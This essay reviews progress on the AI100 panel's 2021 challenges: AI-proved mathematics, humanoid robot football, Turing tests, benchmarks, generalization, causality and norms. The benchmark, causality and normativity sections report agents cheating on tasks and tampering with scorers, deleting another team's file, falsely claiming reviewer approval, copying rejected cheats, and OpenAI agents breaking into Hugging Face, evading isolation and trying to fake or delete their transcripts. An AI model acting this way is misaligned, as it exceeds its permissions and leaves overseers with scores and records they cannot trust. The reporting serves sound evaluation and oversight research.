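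The 2021 panel cited AlphaFold's 2020 success as an example of how loosely defined challenges can inspire breakthroughs, and listed the AI Scientist separately as something still to be built.

### Do the 2026 proofs count?

One argument for counting them is their importance. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the panel allowed for "other relevant recognition", and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would earn a human mathematician almost any award in the field. The October release of results on 372 problems also looks like the steady flow of discoveries that Kitano wanted. His idea extended beyond laboratories, since he praised the Ramanujan Machine, a program that generates conjectures, as a new perspective on automated discovery.

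The case against counting the goal as met rests mostly on the other parts of the criterion. People chose the problems, so the AI systems made no strategic decision about what to study. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician also steered the search. The systems had no experiments to design and no messy data to collect. They were also bad at explaining their biggest result, the unreadable Riemann proof.

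Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof quickly and easily. In biomedicine, Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". She reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but says the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still "often anecdotal".

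The proofs therefore meet the standard for importance but not for autonomy. They also raise the question of who should get credit, which Sidley (2026) discussed in *Crossed Wires* soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement. If a company's agents solve a problem in a few days, a prize committee has to decide whether to honor the company, the people who wrote the prompts, the mathematicians whose work the AI learned from, or nobody.

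### Is 2050 a good date for the AI scientist?

In October 2025 Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, expected AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". Ross King, the chemical engineer behind Adam and Eve and an organizer of the challenge, was almost certain it would happen but unsure whether it would take 10 years or 50. Others were much more skeptical. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that AI systems learn about the world only through data, which makes it hard for them to generate new questions, and he thought talk of doing without human scientists was hype (Scientific American).

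AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made the early forecasts look better, and it is now hard to argue that a system trained on existing human work can't produce anything new. Kambhampati's point about questions has held up better, since people still choose nearly all of them. Some Nobel laureates want that to continue. Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize said that AI could be a new beginning for science if researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026).

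The challenge has been partly met, and 2050 now looks more conservative than ambitious as a target for a Nobel-quality discovery. The prize itself could take longer, because Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery. AlphaFold's four-year wait was unusually short.

### RoboCup's goal

RoboCup's goal is for autonomous robots to beat the World Cup champions. Kitano also required the robots to be humanoid, which rules out fast machines on wheels, but the 2021 panel left out this condition. The panel also mentioned an alternative goal, a championship team of humans and robots playing together, which puts more weight on cooperation.

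RoboCup has been useful even if no team ever meets its 2050 goal. Kiva Systems, the warehouse robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, grew largely out of technology from Cornell University's RoboCup team. Robots from RoboCup's rescue league searched the ruins of the World Trade Center and surveyed the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant.

Peter Stone, who chaired AI100's standing committee when the 2021 report came out, co-led the University of Texas team at RoboCup 2026 (Irving, 2026, *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*).

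### Robot football in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots still played football in small teams in 2025. That June, Beijing hosted a three-a-side tournament in which staff carried two fallen robots off on stretchers. Tsinghua University beat China Agricultural University 5–3 in the final, then won RoboCup's adult-size humanoid title in Brazil and a five-a-side tournament at the first World Humanoid Robot Games.

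RoboCup 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, attracted 364 teams from 45 countries. Tsinghua defended its title in the 22-team large-size humanoid league. It won its knockout matches 9–1, 8–0 and 5–0 before beating China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final, as 陈 (2026) reported in *清华团队卫冕机器人世界杯人形机器人足球大型组冠军*. These scores suggest that a few teams are far ahead of the rest.

The contest also had its first 11-a-side humanoid match, between B-Human from Bremen and HTWK Robots from Leipzig (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*). Playing with eleven robots a side tests teamwork much better than playing with three, because more robots have to share the field, pass and keep out of each other's way.

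Both German teams and Tsinghua used robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. Thirty-eight teams used Booster's robots, up from five the year before, and they won every gold medal for two-legged humanoids, according to 刘 and 魏 (2026), in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*. Teams used to spend much of their effort building a robot that could walk. With a standard body, they can work on vision, decisions and teamwork instead, the company told Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*. Booster has an interest in making this claim, but the medals support it.

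RoboCup also holds a yearly match between people and a winning robot team. In 2021 AI100 wrote that humans still dominated it "even in their researcher clothes", although the best robots occasionally scored. The robots in these matches have usually been wheeled, so they never have to balance on one leg to kick. A goal against the researchers is good evidence of progress in passing and shooting, but little evidence of whether a humanoid could do the same.

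### What the robots still lack

The panel's verdict that play was "far from real-world soccer" still holds. The most obvious gap is size. Tsinghua's robot, the Booster T1, is about 1.2 meters tall, roughly the height of a seven-year-old, and weighs around 30 kilograms. RoboCup's largest humanoids have recently played on fields of about 14 by 9 meters, and a World Cup pitch has more than 50 times that area.

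Some humanoid robots can already run long distances, but a footballer has to sprint, brake and turn sharply, often while looking somewhere else. Top players reach more than nine meters per second. Ball control is harder to measure than running and probably harder to achieve. A player may have to stop a fast pass with one touch, or head a ball while jumping against a defender, but today's robots mostly play a ball rolling along the ground.

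Physical contact is another difficulty. The rules of football allow players to challenge each other shoulder to shoulder, and a robot that fell over each time would lose. Making it heavier and stronger would help it stay up, but would also make it more dangerous to human opponents and, in a mixed team, to its human teammates. Its battery also has to last through 45 minutes of hard running before it can be changed at half-time, and a bigger battery adds weight.

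Better software alone can't solve these problems, which is why the AI Scientist challenge has moved faster. The RoboCup challenge remains open, and meeting it would also require the World Cup champions to agree to play. The project is 29 years into a 53-year plan and has only just fielded two full humanoid teams, so at its past pace it would seem unlikely to meet the goal by 2050. Progress may speed up, though, because companies with budgets no university team could match now build humanoids for factories and homes. These robots need much of what a robot footballer needs, including balance, long battery life and safety around people.

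## Conversation, generalization, causality and human norms

AI has met the Turing test in its usual form, because people now find it hard to tell an AI from a human in a text conversation. Progress on the panel's three broader research questions is harder to judge.

### Four versions of the Turing test

Alan Turing's 1950 version grew out of a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's best-known numbers come from a prediction separate from this criterion. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

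Most researchers now use a simpler form, in which the machine tries to pass for a person of any kind. Barbara Grosz, who studies communication between people and machines, wanted to replace the game altogether. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (2012), she argued that people mostly use language to get things done together, so a game whose only purpose is winning leaves out much of what matters. In her test, the machine works on a team for a long time. It doesn't have to act like a person, but its teammates shouldn't notice that it isn't one. The 2021 panel proposed a fourth version.

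| Version | What the machine has to do | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1950 | Imitate a woman in writing as well as a man can | Open |
| Modern form | Pass for a person in a text conversation | Met |
| Grosz, 2012 | Work on a team over the long term without people noticing that it isn't human | Open |
| AI100 panel, 2021 | Converse fluently without anyone mistaking it for a person | Partly met |

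*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) provides the best evidence on the modern form of the test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Random guessing would pick the AI half the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

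GPT-4.5 did this only after the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would admit to being an AI. That's reasonable, but knowing what makes someone seem human is part of the skill, and people supplied that knowledge here.

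Later tests have weakened this objection and the worry that five minutes is too short. In a 15-minute repeat with the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona for a test in Finnish. They had predicted it would fail, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. After games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right twice. With only 36 games, the test could have missed a modest advantage for the judges.

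Passing the Turing test says less about intelligence than Turing hoped. He imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of the games in the five-minute tests included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Ben Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 73% of the spoken dialogues they judged.

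Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. Whether a machine can succeed at his original game is still an open question, because that game asks interrogators to identify a woman, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were trying to identify a person. A model that can play an introverted 19-year-old would probably do well at the original game.

Grosz's version is much further off, since even the Finnish games lasted less than two hours. She thought the clearest sign of failure was a mistake that made people ask, "How could it be so stupid?" Models still make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 easy questions that at least one model got wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

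Whether AI meets the panel's version depends mostly on the people who deploy it, because they can instruct the same model to disclose that it is an AI or to deny it. The panel pointed to a 2021 proposal for a European law on disclosure. That proposal became the EU's AI Act, which set August 2, 2026 as the date from which providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The duty should help with legitimate businesses, but scammers will probably ignore it.

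### The argument against benchmarks

The panel based its case against relying on benchmarks partly on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, time spent on test practice takes away from time spent making students curious, so a bigger bonus can produce higher scores but a worse education. The school may do better by paying a flat salary.

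AI100 applied this to AI researchers, who can easily measure a model's accuracy on a standard dataset but not how well it serves people. It blamed racial and gender bias in AI partly on researchers who aimed only for accuracy and didn't check whether the data represented everyone.

Since then, a related problem has appeared in AI systems themselves. Developers train agents by rewarding them for success on tasks, and some agents learn to cheat. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often this happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

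Cheating goes further than the effect Holmström and Milgrom described. A teacher who drills students for a test still teaches them what is on it, while an agent that tampers with its scorer may not do the task at all. But the results support the panel's broader point that a score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so the raw score overstated their performance by more than half.

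The wide range in Gray Swan's results also shows that this kind of cheating isn't inevitable. The seven best results came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and both companies train their models heavily with rewards. This may be because the companies have learned to detect cheating and stop rewarding it.

A cheating rate is also a benchmark, so developers who aim for a low one could end up with agents that behave well only in situations like the test's. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes them harder to train for. Evidence from ordinary use also helps. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found serious cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has urged evaluators to look for cheating in the transcripts of agents'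 work and to share what they find.

### Generalizability

The panel expected robust generalization to need a mix of logic and statistics, and probably the ability to learn from a few examples. The ARC-AGI puzzles test that ability fairly directly. François Chollet designed the first set in 2019, while at Google. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, memorizing old answers is little help.

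GPT-3 solved none of the original ARC tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them using a great deal of computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set. It reports that the original set was by then too easy to distinguish between strong solvers, because capable people could solve over 97% of it without much effort. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the harder set in February 2026.

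High scores on new puzzles don't guarantee consistency. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, tests consistency with families of four questions, an original and three variants with the same logic but different names, order or layout. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

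Getting all 16 answers right is a strict requirement. People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the 16-answer test, so their results can't show that models are less consistent than people.

These results may mean that the panel was wrong about logic. The models had no calculator, code or other tools, yet GPT-6.2 Astra got every answer right in 98% of the families on mathematics and following rules. Models that failed one question in a family usually got the other three right, so the failures look more like occasional slips than a missing ability. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and a logic engine wouldn't fix those.

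The other reading is that AI systems acquired logic in a different way. Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers reduced this reasoning in Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability on mathematics and following rules fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its reliability on vision hardly changed. Working through a problem in explicit steps is a lot like symbolic reasoning, although the models learned to do it through statistical training. In mathematics, researchers have also combined language models with Lean, a purely symbolic system.

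The first reading fits the panel's words better, since general-purpose models improved greatly without a separate logical component. If any step-by-step reasoning counts as the combination, the expectation was correct but too vague to guide research.

Generalization is still only partly solved. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they mostly solved the other three. The panel described a similar weakness in 2021, when systems still had trouble if some kinds of examples became more or less common.

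Models can also generalize behavior that nobody wants. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed some agents a teammate's successful cheat and then gave them a new problem. Of these agents, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

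### Causality

A system can predict very well without understanding causes. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Took the drug | Recovery rate with the drug | Recovery rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 90% | 80% |

Of the 100 patients who took the drug, 58 recovered, compared with 70 of the 100 who didn't take it. A system that only learns patterns would correctly predict that a patient on the drug is less likely to recover.

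But the drug works. If the doctors gave it to all 200 patients, 140 would recover, and if they gave it to none, 110 would. To predict this, a system has to account for the effect of severity on both who gets the drug and who recovers, by comparing treated and untreated patients who are equally ill.

The hardest question is what would have happened otherwise. Ana was severely ill, took the drug and recovered, but she might have recovered without it. If the drug never harms anyone, the 30 in 100 severe patients who would recover without it are all among the 50 who recover with it, so the chance that Ana would have recovered anyway is 30 in 50, or 60%. If the drug harms some patients, the chance is lower, and doctors couldn't work out how much lower even from a perfect trial that only compared recovery rates.

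In 2021 the panel thought AI systems had only a very limited ability to answer the second and third kinds of question. This is difficult to test in language models because their training data describes so many real trials. A model's answer that a drug works may come from a published result. Most people know that smoking causes cancer in the same way. The panel's harder requirement was to predict the effects of *novel* interventions, which nobody has described yet. *Humanity's First Exam* has only eight questions about cause and effect, too few to show whether models can do this.

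Some of the clearest evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages and tried to work out how the automatic scorer judged them. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that the others could learn from. Changing something to see what happens is the standard way to learn about causes, and it got the agents further than any could have gone alone. But they made an important mistake in believing that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

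AI agents can now discover some causes by experiment, at least in software, where a test takes seconds. Their record elsewhere is weaker. The model that predicted a planet's orbit without finding the laws behind it shows that a model can predict well from patterns alone.

The panel left open whether a system could learn good causal models from text alone, without interaction. Developers now train leading models on images as well as text and have them practice tasks by trial and error, so the models' successes can't show whether text alone would have been enough.

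### Normativity

The panel called it naive to think that anyone can define a core set of universal values and build it directly into AI. Even "do not kill" has exceptions that vary by society, such as the death penalty. Because everyone wants to travel fast, engineers also design highways knowing that some people will die on them. The panel added that many people value the right of groups and nations to govern themselves, so an AI system built on Western values will violate the values of others.

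This is a strong argument against a complete list of values but a weaker one against a short list of prohibitions. Societies that disagree about executions still agree that nobody may kill a neighbor for his car. The panel's own appeal to self-determination also relies on a value it considers widely shared.

Part of knowing a community's norms is sounding like a member, and models have become good at that. Segersven and Henttonen describe their Finnish test as a test of whether an AI system can seem to belong to a particular social world. The results vary by community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. A model can also sound Finnish without sharing or respecting what Finns consider acceptable.

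Vaid's experiments come closer to testing whether agents follow norms. People learn what is acceptable from what others do and from what others condemn. The AI agents learned readily from what others did. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. They were much worse at learning from condemnation, which a competent member of a community would have taken as a warning. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

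The panel also separated explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank explains a refused loan when it tells the applicant that her debts were too high for her income. To justify the refusal, it has to show someone who can overrule it that judging people this way is lawful and fair. The panel therefore wanted independent third parties to be able to review an AI system's account of what it did and why.

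The Hugging Face investigation shows how far such review has progressed. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. But OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they said theirs was incomplete. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts, which reviewers depend on.

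METR could explain the agents' behavior but had no power to decide whether OpenAI had acted acceptably or to order changes. European data protection law has gone further for decisions about individuals. Since 2018, it has let people contest some fully automated decisions and have a human review them. The reviewer usually works for the organization that made the decision, so anyone who wants an independent ruling still has to go to a regulator or a court.
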